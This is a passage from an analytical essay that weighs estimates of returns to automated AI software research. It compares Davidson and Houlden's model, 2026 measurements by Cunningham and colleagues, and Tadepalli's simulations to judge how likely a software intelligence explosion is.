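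With that correction, the median path would never accelerate. But the correction puts image recognition in 2017 and language models in 2025 on the same path, which is questionable. Returns may be higher in a newer field because its researchers have had less time to use up the easy ideas.

Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett (2025) as doubting that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. If "last" means that progress keeps accelerating, the model often gives a similar result. An order of magnitude of training efficiency is about 6.6 doublings of S. With a ceiling 88 doublings away, acceleration ends within those 6.6 doublings whenever r0 is below 1.08, which happens in about 45% of the simulation's draws.

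But doubting fast progress as a whole requires a much larger disagreement with the published estimates. With the other inputs at their medians, the pace returns to its pre-automation value within one order of magnitude only if r0 is about 0.4, the bottom of the range. Even with an r0 of 0.8, progress stays faster than before automation for more than three orders of magnitude. A strong shortage of computing power for experiments, which the standard model rules out, could still end the fast progress early.

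### Estimates from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues measure the feedback loop as it operates now, while people still do part of the research. They estimate that each capability point raises productivity by 9%. Self-sustaining acceleration would need 15%, so the loop has about 60% of the required strength. Over the 16 points of progress they consider, engineers reported becoming four times as productive, but would have had to become about nine times as productive for the acceleration to sustain itself.

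This does not contradict a starting r of 1.2, because the standard model begins at full automation and much of today's research still depends on people. The loop could be too weak now but become strong enough once research is fully automated.

The data that Cunningham and colleagues collected also allow a rough check on r. If research effort triples each year, the data imply returns to total effort, including computing power, of between about 1.1 and 2.1. These must be halved for comparison with r0, because only labour grows in the loop and Davidson and Houlden give it half the weight. Their conversion from training efficiency to research labour then doubles the returns, which restores the range of 1.1 to 2.1 and would favour acceleration. But their correction for fixed hardware scale would reduce the range to about 0.6 to 1.2, before any further decline by the time of full automation. The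 2026 data therefore give no clear reason to raise the median of 1.2, and some reason to think it is too high.

Tadepalli calculates r more directly, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. The main estimate is that efficiency improves about 3.2-fold a year, based on the fall in computation needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

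That figure relies on a few models over a short period, so Tadepalli combines it with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowers it to 2.5-fold. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates, measured in logarithms, is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The main estimate alone would give a ratio of about 1.36.

The capability return, which describes how quickly AI takes over the tasks that still need people, is less of a concern. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. Under Tadepalli's distribution of task lengths, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. The resulting capability return is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 8.2. The efficiency return is weaker than the capability return in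 80% of simulations.

The efficiency return exceeds 1 in 56% of Tadepalli's simulations, and both returns exceed 1 in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it is only the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Adding a ceiling makes large accelerations less common. If r0 follows Tadepalli's distribution for the efficiency return, with p at 0.3 and the ceiling 88 doublings away, the pace at least doubles in about 30% of cases. This falls to about 19% with the ceiling 44 doublings away.

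Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates of the returns to software research, including two by Ho and Whitfill (2025). The next table shows the peak pace if r starts at each central estimate, again with a p of 0.3.

| Estimate | Central value | Range | Peak relative to starting pace, N = 44 | Peak relative to starting pace, N = 88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1 | 1 |
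| Tadepalli, efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| Ho and Whitfill, image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.23 | 1.5 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.4 | 12 |

The estimate for language models stands out and concerns the technology most relevant to the loop. But it describes past research by people with a growing supply of hardware, so using it as r0 leaves out most of Davidson and Houlden's adjustments. Applying only their 30% decline before full automation would lower the estimate to 1.3 and the highest peak in the table from 12 to 1.8 times the starting pace.

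*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds signs of returns above 1 in several areas of AI, but describes the data as weak and the models as badly specified. It recommends targeted experiments.

In Tadepalli's model, the growth rate of efficiency is the most useful number to measure. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.
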